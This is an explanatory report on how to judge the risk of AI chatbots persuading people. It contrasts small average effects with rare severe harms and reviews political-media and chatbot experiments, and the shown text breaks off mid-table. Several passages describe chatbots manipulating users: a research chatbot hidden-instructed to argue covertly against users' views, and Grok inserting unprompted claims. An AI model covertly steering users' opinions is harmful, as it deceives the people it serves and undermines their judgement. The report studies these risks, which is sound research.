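# Small average effects and rare severe harms in judging AI persuasion risk

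## What does an average effect measure, and what can it hide?

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems, mostly chatbots, to change what people believe or do. In the last few years, researchers have run many experiments in which a chatbot argues with a paid participant about an election candidate, climate change, vaccines or a conspiracy theory, and opinions usually move. People disagree about how much to worry. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers mostly report the average change in opinion, while some of the feared harms would fall on very few people, such as a user who slides into a delusion over weeks of conversation or a minister who takes bad advice in a crisis.

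There are roughly three views of AI persuasion risk. One is that the risk is exaggerated, since a chatbot that persuades well in an experiment may have few chances to do so outside it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues along these lines, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of AI persuasion in the wild. Another view is that small effects add up, so that a shift nobody would notice in one person matters across a whole population. The third is that the danger lies in rare cases, where a few people or situations account for most of the harm. Because of what an average effect measures, evidence against one of these views may not count against the others.

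### Random assignment and the average treatment effect

To test whether talking to a chatbot makes people more supportive of a policy, a researcher can randomly assign some people to a persuasive conversation (the treatment group) and others to a conversation about something neutral (the control group). Random assignment is needed because people who use chatbots probably already differ from people who don't. With enough people, the two groups start out nearly alike, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so any later gap between them must come from the conversation or from luck. The average treatment effect is this gap, calculated as the mean outcome in the treatment group minus the mean outcome in the control group.

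*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment, in which researchers recruit people, randomly assign them messages or conversations, and then question them. A field experiment uses the same randomisation in ordinary life, or in something close to it. The study included 76,977 participants in the UK, 19 language models (the systems behind chatbots) and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the treatment group ended up 11.8 points closer to the chatbot's side than the control group.

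The 11.8 points are an average, not the effect on any particular person. One person's effect would be the difference between the opinion she holds after the conversation and the opinion she would have held without it, and she only ever holds one of the two. *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression*, a pooled analysis of drug trials, makes the same point about patients, who cannot take the drug and the placebo at once. Comparing each patient before and after treatment does not isolate the drug's effect, since some would have recovered anyway. Survey answers also change for reasons unrelated to the conversation. Randomisation avoids these problems by comparing group averages, so it estimates the average effect but not each person's.

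There are decent reasons to settle for an average effect. Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy (2023) point out in *Causal quartets* that a randomised experiment gives an unbiased estimate of the average effect among its participants. Finding out how the effect differs between kinds of people takes many more participants, 16 times as many under some reasonable assumptions.

### Points, percentage points and standard deviations

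Effects come in several units that are easy to confuse. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, so a rise in support from 40% to 41% is one percentage point. Hackenburg and colleagues also use "percentage points" for points on their 0–100 agreement scale. Someone who goes from 20 to 30 on that scale has moved ten points but still disagrees, so a ten-point effect does not mean that ten people in a hundred changed sides.

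The standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out a set of values is. If answers on a 100-point scale have an SD of 25, an effect of 0.2 SD is five points. Researchers like to report effects in SDs because it lets them compare results from a five-point scale with results from a 100-point scale.

The same effect can look larger or smaller depending on the unit used to report it. In an experiment on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found that one openly persuasive conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 SD, while eight weeks of covert argument in ordinary use shifted them by 0.034 SD. On the study's five-point scale, those shifts are 0.49 and 0.05 points. When the researchers recoded one question as a yes-or-no vote, the same treatments produced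 shifts of 21 percentage points and 1 percentage point. How many votes a given shift in SD changes depends on how many people are close to the line between yes and no.

### One average, many patterns

Almost anyone would call an average shift of 0.1 points on a 100-point scale negligible. Across a million people, the individual shifts must sum to 100,000 points, and many different distributions of shifts produce that total.

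| What happens to the million people | Sum of shifts | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves 0.1 points | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 2,000 people move 50 points, nobody else moves | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 510,000 people move 5 points up, 490,000 move 5 points down | 100,000 | 0.1 |

In the first row, no one would notice a change. In the second, 2,000 people have changed their minds completely, perhaps about something important. In the third, everyone's views have shifted a fair amount, but the shifts nearly cancel out. Statisticians call this variation in an effect heterogeneity, and an experimenter who reports only the average would report the same result in all three cases. The 2,000 people would also be hard to spot in the data, because a random sample of 3,000 would include about six of them, and only about three would be in the treatment group.

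Gelman and colleagues illustrate this with a set of graphs that all show an average effect of 0.1 in abstract units. In one, every individual effect is 0.1. In another, the effects range between 0 and 0.2. In another, they scatter widely on both sides of zero, and in the last, nearly all are zero apart from a few large ones. They also give a medical example, in which a doctor expects a drug to raise survival by 25 percentage points, say from 30% to 55%. Each patient either lives or dies, so the same average can arise in different ways. Out of 1,000 patients, perhaps 300 would live either way, 450 would die either way and the drug saves 250. Or it saves 350 and kills 100. The same applies to votes and any other outcome that either happens or does not. A small average effect on such an outcome is always a complete change in a few people, possibly with some changes in the other direction that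 the average hides.

Average effects can hide large differences between people, a problem doctors have worried about for longer than persuasion researchers have. Vijayaraghavan, Besen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding heterogeneity of treatment effect in critical care trials* that a treatment may be beneficial on average when it helps a small group greatly and has no effect, or causes net harm, in the vast majority. *Individualized prescriptive inference in ischaemic stroke* describes the extreme case, in which two groups of equal size respond in opposite ways and the average tends towards zero however large and careful the trial is.

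The second row of the table is arithmetically possible, but that does not make it likely. Antidepressants also have a small average effect, and many people assume that a subgroup of patients benefits a great deal. According to *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression*, nobody had conclusively shown that such a subgroup exists. An argument from a small average effect to a hidden group of badly affected people likewise needs separate evidence that the group exists.

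If nobody moves in the opposite direction, an average of 0.1 points also means that at most 2,000 people in a million can have moved 50 points or more. In a country of a hundred million, that could still be 200,000 people. If some people do move the other way, this limit no longer holds.

An average effect also depends on who is studied. Gelman and colleagues argue that no single number is "the" effect of a drug, because a different mix of patients gives a different average, and effects also vary between situations and over time. An average from nine-minute chats with paid adults in a quiet month describes those people in those conditions, and it could differ for other people or in other conditions.

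### Four things "rare" can mean

Tail harm is severe harm that affects a small share of people or occurs in a small share of settings. People who worry about it often call the dangerous cases rare, but they do not all mean the same kind of rarity.

Sometimes an average hides people who are unusually susceptible to persuasion. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, list age, mental health, personality and knowledge of the subject among the factors that affect susceptibility. Researchers could in principle find such people in an experiment if they recruited enough of them and knew whom to look for.

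An average effect can depend on exposure, meaning whether, how often and for how long a person meets a persuasive message. The persuasive conversations in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues lasted nine minutes on average. El-Sayed and colleagues mention press reports of a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot. Recruiting more people for nine-minute conversations would not show what effects six weeks of conversation can have.

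In other cases the setting is unusual, though the effect on each person may be ordinary. If one voter in a hundred changes sides, the winner stays the same in a district with a 20-point majority but may change in one where the parties are level. This is why Velez and colleagues, who think survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, still allow that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. An ordinary effect might also matter more in a crisis, if people have hours instead of weeks to check what a chatbot has told them.

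Finally, the person being persuaded may make decisions with unusually large consequences. In October 2026, US lawmakers questioned President Trump's reported reliance on a privately controlled chatbot in foreign policy and warned that its answers could be inaccurate or manipulated, according to AFP's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026). Survey panels do not include heads of state. Even if a president is no easier to persuade than anyone else, a slight change of mind in one official can matter more than a large one in thousands of citizens.

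Real cases can combine these, as when a vulnerable user talks to a chatbot for months. They are still worth separating, because sampling vulnerable people better does not help a researcher understand close elections.

### Persuasion and manipulation

So far this report has used "persuasion" as El-Sayed and colleagues do, for any influence that a person could in theory resist. That includes both rational persuasion, which uses relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Simon uses the word more narrowly, only for reasons that people can inspect and reject. For both, manipulation is influence that bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning.

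In practice, honest argument and manipulation are mixed together. A fitness coach may show a client good evidence that exercise is healthy and also shame the client about their body. An average treatment effect cannot show how much each contributed. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) instructed some chatbots in their experiments to use tactics such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. They still called their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy", because a participant who changed position might have responded to the tactics or to the honest arguments around them.

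On many accounts, manipulation wrongs a person even if nothing bad follows, because it fails to respect their capacity to decide. El-Sayed and colleagues call this process harm and distinguish it from outcome harm, which is damage from what the person goes on to believe or do. Honest persuasion can also cause outcome harm. In their example, someone is convinced for good reasons that a child should eat a nutritious meal, and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to it.

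### Attitude, behaviour and harm

Most persuasion experiments measure attitudes, but the evidence so far suggests that effects on attitudes may not predict effects on behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots try to persuade UK adults to do things such as sign a real petition. In the second of their two experiments, conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points, while support for the petition rose by a modest 0.15 SD. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of chatbot and conversation type, and found almost no correlation between their effects on attitudes and on signing (0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). In the second, the fact-heavy strategy changed attitudes most and increased signing least. With only 15 combinations and eight strategies, the experiments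 could have missed a moderate link. Still, a small effect on attitudes is not proof of a small effect on behaviour.

Measuring a change in attitude or behaviour doesn't measure harm, because the same change can be harmful or beneficial. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for it or against it. Belief rose substantially when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell substantially when it argued against it. A large attitude change is good if a person has dropped a false belief and bad if they have adopted one. It may also be harmless, as when someone changes sides on a tax after hearing sound arguments and never acts on it. The effect of a behaviour also depends on the person. In an example from El-Sayed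 and colleagues, a chatbot persuades people to track their calories, which may help one user reach a healthy weight but endanger another who is already underweight.

Researchers may not deliberately cause severe harm, so they cannot run an experiment to settle how often AI persuasion leads to it. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this and use stand-ins, such as whether participants would give up part of a bonus payment for a trial of a dietary supplement that the researchers had invented. They add that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm across a society. Evidence about severe harm to individuals has to come from what happens to people who use chatbots in their own lives.

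## Why do studies of political media find small effects?

Between the world wars, many people believed that radio and film could sway whole populations, but when social scientists studied an election campaign, they found little evidence of this power. Researchers use the term "minimal effects" for the finding that media and campaign messages change few people's political opinions or votes. Those who think the risk from AI persuasion is exaggerated rely heavily on this research, so it matters why the effects were small and whether the same causes would limit a chatbot's influence.

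### From Erie County to the laboratory

In 1940 Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet followed 600 voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the presidential campaign, interviewing them every month from May to November. In *The People's Choice* (1944) they reported that about half knew in May how they would vote and stuck to it, and only about 8% switched parties. The campaign mostly strengthened existing preferences, partly because voters paid more attention to their own side's material. Lowery and De Fleur's textbook *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* cautions that some of these findings may hold only for the years before television, when the vast majority of voters identified strongly with a party.

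Joseph Klapper reviewed two decades of such research in *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960) and came to a similar view. Klapper argued that media mostly reinforce what audiences already think, because people choose what they read and hear, and because their families and friends help maintain their opinions. But Klapper allowed for exceptions, such as new issues, where people have no opinion to defend and media can be quite effective at giving them one.

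Psychologists who ran experiments were meanwhile finding much larger effects, often changing the opinions of a third to a half of an audience. Hovland (1959), in *Reconciling conflicting results derived from experimental and survey studies of attitude change*, argued that both groups of researchers could be right because they were studying different things. In an experiment, everyone in the treatment group hears the message, while in ordinary life the audience selects itself and tends to agree already. Experimenters usually measure opinions within minutes, while survey researchers wait weeks or months. Experimenters also tend to pick topics on which people can be persuaded, whereas the surveys dealt with deep commitments such as party loyalty. Nearly all of these features of experiments are also present when people are paid to talk with a chatbot for nine minutes.

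Hovland compared studies of different topics and different people. Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013), in *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, tested the same newspaper stories in both a lab and a field experiment in Florida in 2011. They picked 12,000 registered voters at random from households that did not take the local paper. They invited half to a university computer lab, where a randomly chosen treatment group read four stories about state politics. They sent half of the other 6,000 free Sunday papers containing the same stories, and mailed all 6,000 a questionnaire about a week after the first paper came.

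Jerit and colleagues found significantly larger effects in the lab than in the field, especially on questions closely tied to the stories. The gap narrowed when the delay between the stories and the questions was more similar in the two settings. But they could not tell who had read the free newspaper, so the smaller field effect reflects both people who read the stories without being influenced and people who threw the paper away.

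### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller built a model that keeps these two kinds of failure apart. A person must first receive a message, which means coming across it and understanding it, and then either accepts or rejects it. The share of people persuaded is the product of the two steps:

share persuaded = share who receive the message × share of receivers who accept it

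People who follow politics closely receive most political messages, but they reject more of them because they know enough to notice when a message conflicts with their views. People who ignore politics would accept more messages but receive very few.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10% of inattentive people receive a campaign message and 60% of those accept it, so 6% change their minds. Among moderately attentive people, half receive it and 30% of those accept it, so 15% change their minds. Among very attentive people, 90% receive it and 5% of those accept it, so 4.5% change their minds. If a researcher pays everyone to sit down and read the message, nearly everyone receives it, and the share persuaded among the inattentive rises from 6% to about 60%, even though they are no more gullible and the message is no better. The large effect in the experiment and the small one outside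 it are both correct for the same people and the same message.

Campaigns usually compete with other campaigns, so Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, extended the model to two opposing streams of messages. A person who receives both has reasons to change their opinion in either direction and may end up with the one they started with.

In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, published two decades after his main book on the model, Zaller (2012) still thought the model's core was sound but wrote that the book had overstated how far political leaders shape opinion. He drew on work by Gabriel Lenz, who found that voters readily adopt their party leaders' positions on major issues but give those positions little weight when they vote. If so, even an accurate measure of opinion change can exaggerate the political consequences.

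### Forty-nine field experiments

Until the 2000s, most evidence on campaigns came from surveys, and randomised field experiments were rare. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier studies of American campaigns with nine new ones. The campaigns used post, phone calls, doorstep visits, television and online advertisements. Most of the 49 studies were randomised, but a few, including two of the new ones, compared changes over time or relied on accidental differences in who was contacted.

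In the earlier studies, contact within two months of a general election changed vote choice by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). That is about one voter persuaded for every 800 contacted, or about one in 175 at the upper end of the interval. Kalla and Broockman concluded that the best estimate of the effect was zero.

Few of those studies had measured the effect of face-to-face contact precisely, although a conversation on the doorstep seemed the most likely way to change someone's mind. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran their own experiments with Working America, a door-to-door canvassing organisation. It first enrolled voters in an online survey with dozens of questions on various subjects, so that they would be less likely to connect the survey with a later visit. Canvassers then gave each voter who answered the door either a political message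 or a placebo message. The comparison included only these voters, so people who didn't answer could not dilute the measured effect. In the randomised experiments that measured opinions within two months of the 2016 election, the average effect was −0.005 SD, with a standard error of 0.020.

The same canvassing organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 percentage points in the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, so poor canvassing alone does not explain the small effects. Other studies also found larger effects when voters could not rely on party labels. Campaigns on ballot measures, in which citizens vote directly on a proposal, moved votes by about 3 percentage points on average.

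Kalla and Broockman found a few exceptions in general elections too. In Oregon in 2008, a group that supported abortion rights surveyed voters to find those who agreed with it. Many of these voters did not realise that their Republican senator did not consistently support abortion rights. The group sent them leaflets about his record, and support moved by 3.9 percentage points. In North Carolina in 2016, canvassers left flyers attacking the governor over an unpopular law about which bathrooms transgender people could use. Black voters appeared to move towards the governor's opponent, but white voters appeared to move towards the governor. The organisation learned this only because it had run an experiment, and it then removed many white voters from its list.

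In the North Carolina case, an average would hide opposite effects. Kalla and Broockman report in a short brief that, in one state, using such experiments to choose whom to visit gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than using polls, experience and intuition. Still, they found no type of voter who was reliably easier to persuade across their studies, and they warned that the exceptions might be flukes. The small averages in this research do not seem to hide a large group of easily persuaded voters, though a campaign can sometimes find a small group at considerable expense.

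### What keeps the effects small

Inattention accounts for much of why effects are smaller in the field than in the laboratory, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Working America's canvassers spoke to voters in person and still had no average effect near the general election. This supports doubts about AI persuasion, because getting someone to listen may not be enough to persuade them.

Timing also matters. In a few experiments, researchers measured the effect of the same kind of contact both early in a campaign and close to election day. Kalla and Broockman compiled the estimates below, which are in percentage points of support.

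| Kind of contact | Early contact, measured soon after | Early contact, measured later | Contact near the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflets by post, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television advertisements, Texas governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Doorstep canvassing, Ohio senator | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

The early effects are fairly large, but they had disappeared when the researchers asked again, and none of the estimates in the last column is clearly different from zero. The television effect was gone within a week. Late contact had little effect even at first. A researcher who took only the first measurement in each row would have concluded that campaigns persuade people quite well.

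Kalla and Broockman think competing messages explain both patterns. Early on, a leaflet may be the only thing a voter has recently heard about a candidate. By October, voters have already got most of what they care to remember from news coverage and both campaigns, and many of them decide by party label. This differs from an older idea that rival campaigns each have large effects that cancel out. In an experiment that randomises individual voters, the other side cannot aim its reply only at the treatment group, so an effective message would still produce a difference between the groups.

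People may also resist because their views are already firm. Partisans may reject anything that reflects badly on their own side, or they may be open to new information but already know so much that one more fact changes little. Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, tried to separate these explanations with four survey experiments on 113,742 people during the 2020 presidential election, when voters knew much more about Donald Trump than about Joe Biden. Messages about Biden should have worked better than messages about Trump if existing knowledge were the main obstacle, while neither should have had much effect if it were party loyalty.

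In *When Information About Candidates Persuades Voters*, an interview with Grossmann (2022), Kalla reported that messages for or against Biden moved the vote margin by about four points, compared with one and a half for messages about Trump. Specific claims worked better than vague ones, and even strong Republicans moved towards Biden after reading favourable messages. Kalla warned against taking the effect sizes literally, because participants answered right after reading, and said the differences between messages were what mattered.

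Small effects are less reassuring about AI if voters resist campaign messages because they have already heard the arguments, rather than out of blind loyalty, which would make them resist chatbots too. A chatbot can supply specific, unfamiliar facts, which could make it more persuasive than a leaflet, at least on subjects that people know little about. Simon notes that in recent experiments the chatbots that give many facts persuade best. Studies may also find small effects because ordinary campaign messages are poor. Kalla compared them with early attempts to raise turnout by post, which failed until researchers found that social pressure worked.

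### Objections from media researchers

Todd Gitlin argued in *Media Sociology: The Dominant Paradigm* (1978) that Lazarsfeld and his followers had defined media effects so narrowly, as short-term changes in individual attitudes, that they were bound to find little. News organisations also influence which subjects people think about and which political arrangements seem normal. If coverage keeps millions of people attached to the opinions they already hold, a before-and-after survey will record no effect, though maintaining those opinions may be a considerable form of power.

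Gitlin's point about scope is fair. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that their experiments do not measure the effects of a candidate's positions or of media coverage. But an influence that never appears as a change in anyone is very hard to test, and Gitlin's argument does not make a leaflet any more persuasive than the experiments found it to be. The evidence for minimal effects concerns particular messages, so it cannot settle how much power a medium has over public life.

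Lance Bennett and Shanto Iyengar started a different argument with *A New Era of Minimal Effects?* (2008). When there were three television networks, people with no interest in politics saw the evening news because little else was on. Cable and the internet let these people avoid the news and let partisans pick outlets they agreed with. Bennett and Iyengar therefore expected the media to change even fewer minds than before.

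Lance Holbert, Kelly Garrett and Laurel Gleason replied in 2010 that persuasion includes forming and strengthening attitudes as well as reversing them, so media may still strongly affect people who choose material they agree with. They added that people who look for information are motivated to think about it, and that attitudes formed through careful thought tend to last. In their view, choice strengthens reinforcement and may also strengthen some persuasion. The two sides disagree more about what should count as an effect than about how audiences behave. When someone half believes something false and looks for confirmation, the harm could come from strengthening that belief.

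The evidence hardest to reconcile with minimal effects comes from Fox News, a conservative American television channel launched in 1996. Cable companies added it in some towns years before others, and the timing was close to random, so Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan could treat the rollout as a natural experiment. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), they found that the Republican share of the presidential vote rose 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more between 1996 and 2000 in towns that got the channel than in towns that didn't. They estimated that Fox had persuaded 3% to 28% of its viewers who were not already Republicans, depending on how they counted the audience.

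In *Bias in Cable News* (2017), Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu used another accident, the numbers that cable systems give to channels. People watch a channel more if its number is low. Where a low number led people to watch an extra two and a half minutes of Fox a week, the Republican vote share rose by about 0.3 percentage points. That is a large effect for so little viewing, and larger than the average effect of the leaflets and phone calls.

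Both pairs of researchers tested whether cable companies had chosen towns or channel numbers for reasons connected with local politics, and found little sign of it. Defenders of minimal effects can still raise this possibility, but I think most would agree that a better reply is that the results are compatible.

Kalla and Broockman measured the effect of one added contact, such as an uninvited visit from a canvasser, whereas Fox viewers choose to watch night after night. They accept that many effects too small to detect could add up over a whole campaign. The Fox studies therefore limit how far the finding of minimal effects generalizes. It is well supported for single, unrequested messages close to a general election, but much less so for a source that people return to for years.

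### From campaigns to chatbots

Simon applies the argument to AI, saying that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view the person already holds is harder still. A chatbot's arguments cost almost nothing to produce, but a campaign must still pay to reach people. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, with that expense included, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods. This saving would be useful to a campaign but would not radically change the economics of persuasion.

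Simon had made a related case with Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), which argued that demand limits the spread of misinformation more than supply does. The internet already holds more false claims than anyone could read. Most people see few of them, and a small, very active minority accounts for most of the exposure. If AI multiplies the supply, what the typical person reads should barely change. This is a good argument about the average person, but it is less reassuring about the minority who seek out misinformation.

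Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*. They expect AI to reinforce existing habits, most people to keep consuming little political news, and public opinion to remain hard to change durably on a large scale. Nickerson and Rogers (2020) warned in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think* that tests of isolated messages probably overstate what campaigns achieve amid the noise of real politics. Even the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose researchers helped run the largest persuasion experiments, considers it unclear how far people would hold long, fact-filled political conversations with a chatbot without being recruited for a study.

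The whole argument holds for a chatbot that a political party builds to win votes. Few people would open it, those who did would mostly be supporters, and the other party would have its own. But many people already use general-purpose chatbots for help with work, health or personal troubles. They aren't looking for political persuasion, but anyone who can change the chatbot's answers can reach them without buying their attention. Nyhan and colleagues themselves expect some of AI's largest political effects to come from governments that use their control over its development to build in favoured narratives.

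The other causes of small effects weaken to different degrees when people choose to use the chatbot themselves. Decay matters less if the user returns every day, because each conversation can renew the effect of the one before. Someone who reads the news and talks to friends still hears competing messages, but a person who discusses a private suspicion only with the chatbot may not. Firm prior views still make people hard to persuade. Most people have such views on party politics, which may partly explain why eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions so little in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, even though its participants were using the chatbot anyway.

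Many private questions are more like Klapper's new issues. Someone wondering whether to stop a medication, or whether a neighbour is spying on them, has no party label to go by and no opposing campaign to listen to. The field experiments on voters did not test this kind of persuasion, so we cannot infer the size of its effects from their near-zero averages.

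## How far does AI move opinions in experiments and in ordinary use?

Researchers have tested chatbots both on paid survey participants and in something close to ordinary use, and the results differ about as much as Hovland would have expected. In survey experiments, a single conversation about a policy typically moves the average participant by about a tenth of the scale, which is a large shift for political persuasion. In the field experiment that Velez and colleagues published in November 2026, eight weeks of covert argument had about a tenth of the effect of one such conversation. It is therefore fairly accurate to call the average effect small in ordinary use, but not in survey experiments, though the evidence on ordinary use is much thinner.

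### One conversation in a survey experiment

Hackenburg and colleagues tested several leading commercial models in experiments on 707 British political issues, published in *Science* in 2025. The models moved opinions by 8.6 to 11.8 points out of 100, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The lowest and highest figures came from two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the training OpenAI gave them after the main phase. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of only 1.6 points.

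GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive when it talked with people than when they read a 200-word message it had written. Chatbots told to supply facts and evidence moved people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

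Voters have firmer opinions about candidates than about most policies, so elections are a harder test of AI persuasion. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Hause Lin and colleagues reported experiments they ran before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes the American experiment, in which more than 2,000 people talked with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. That is well below the effects on policy opinions, but Tadepalli notes that the effects in this research were several times larger than those of typical political advertisements.

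Lin and colleagues took their figures for advertisements from older studies with different participants. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) directly compared versions of Anthropic's Claude with real campaign videos and found no consistent difference in persuasive effect. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the test with newer models from four companies. One question was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a 30–60 second video.

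The newer models therefore beat the advertisement, but they also took more of each person's time. The median chatbot wrote 614 words, several times what a speaker can say in a minute. A campaign keeps this advantage only if people will read that much.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders, including people who persuade competitively or for a living. Across four experiments, 6,923 people typed messages to a partner without knowing whether it was a human or an AI. The human persuaders included ordinary paid participants, the top tenth of a four-round persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

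Ordinary participants moved opinions by 4.7 points out of 100, the tournament's best performers by 7.2, and the debaters by 8.3. The chatbots moved them by about 13. In a later experiment, professional canvassers who had held a median of 10,000 conversations in their careers moved opinions by 6.9 points, 5.9 less than the chatbots.

The researchers then gave the debaters a tool that showed what the chatbot that had beaten them would have written at any point in their old conversations. This helped a little at most. The researchers closed the gap only by slowing the chatbot down, so that it wrote about 50 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 words almost instantly. At that pace it made about 12 checkable claims in a conversation, compared with 37 before, and did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come from the volume of information it provides, which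 only works on someone willing to read it.

The chatbots also did well at getting people to act. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. In the separate research on political action, Hackenburg and colleagues found increases in petition signing of 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These are real actions, but they required little money or effort, and people took them during a paid session.

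### Eight weeks of covert argument

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and users noticed at once. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what a company could achieve by steering its chatbot more subtly.

They built a chatbot service with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and emailed invitations to nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 people enrolled and spent four weeks getting used to it, partly through paid tasks such as planning a trip. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

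- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. It could do so at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences.
- A control group of 1,106 used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- The remaining 632 also used the unmodified chatbot, but in the final survey they had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI.

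Over the eight weeks, every participant earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on any subject. The researchers chose universal basic income (UBI) to give covert persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on it, it fits naturally into conversations about jobs and money, and AI companies might want to promote it.

The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 SD (95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.069), compared with 0.36 SD for the open conversation. The researchers recoded the question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as a vote. On that question, the gain was 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) from the covert arguments and 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) from the open conversation. The data are therefore compatible with covert persuasion changing no votes, and also with it changing nearly four in a hundred.

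Both estimates come from the same experiment, which makes them easier to compare. The open conversation moved people by 0.49 points on a scale from 1 to 5, about 12% of the scale's range, which is close to the 12 or 13 points out of 100 in the British experiments. Evidently the participants were no harder to persuade than survey participants usually are, and the two estimates differ because of how the argument reached them.

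Seven weekly surveys during the treatment period showed no detectable difference between the groups and no upward trend. This is some evidence against the idea that the effects of small covert nudges accumulate in the same person, but the experiment was not a strong test of it because there were so few nudges.

### Why the covert effect was so small

The most obvious reason is that many people never heard the argument. The chatbot raised UBI in only about 3.4% of the treatment group's conversations. After five weeks, two thirds of the group had not encountered it, so the researchers added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to the service for all participants. By the end of the eight weeks, 40% of the treatment group had still not encountered it.

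But missing exposure explains only part of the gap. About half the treatment group had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. If each of them had moved as far as people did after the open conversation, the average for the whole group would have been about 0.18 SD, five times what the researchers found. They estimated the effect on those reached by dividing the average effect by the increase in the share of people who heard such an argument:

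0.034 SD ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.068 SD

If the hidden instruction did not influence people who never heard the argument, then low exposure roughly halved the effect, and something else cut it by a further factor of five.

One possible explanation is that the mentions were brief. The sentences naming UBI totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one, and the covert mentions came while the user was thinking about something else. A few more mentions did not obviously increase persuasion. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most opportunities to bring up UBI. The top third had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, yet the top third were no more persuaded.

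Before the launch, the researchers tested both models in single open conversations about UBI with 1,000 paid participants. Both were persuasive, with effects of 0.56 and 0.82 SD.

Secrecy does not seem to have been the main obstacle either. In a pilot on the same service, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media's effects on mental health with a chatbot. Some got a chatbot with a hidden instruction to defend those effects, and the others got a balanced one. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD. The pilot was less formal and the researchers had not registered it in advance, but it suggests that a covert slant can work reasonably well once the user is discussing the topic.

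There is also a difference in timing that makes the tenfold gap look larger than it might otherwise. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, but by the final survey many of the covert mentions were weeks old. Other experiments show how quickly the effects of a chatbot conversation fade:

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the first effect left |
|---|---|---|
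| Velez and colleagues, social media pilot | 3 weeks | 58% |
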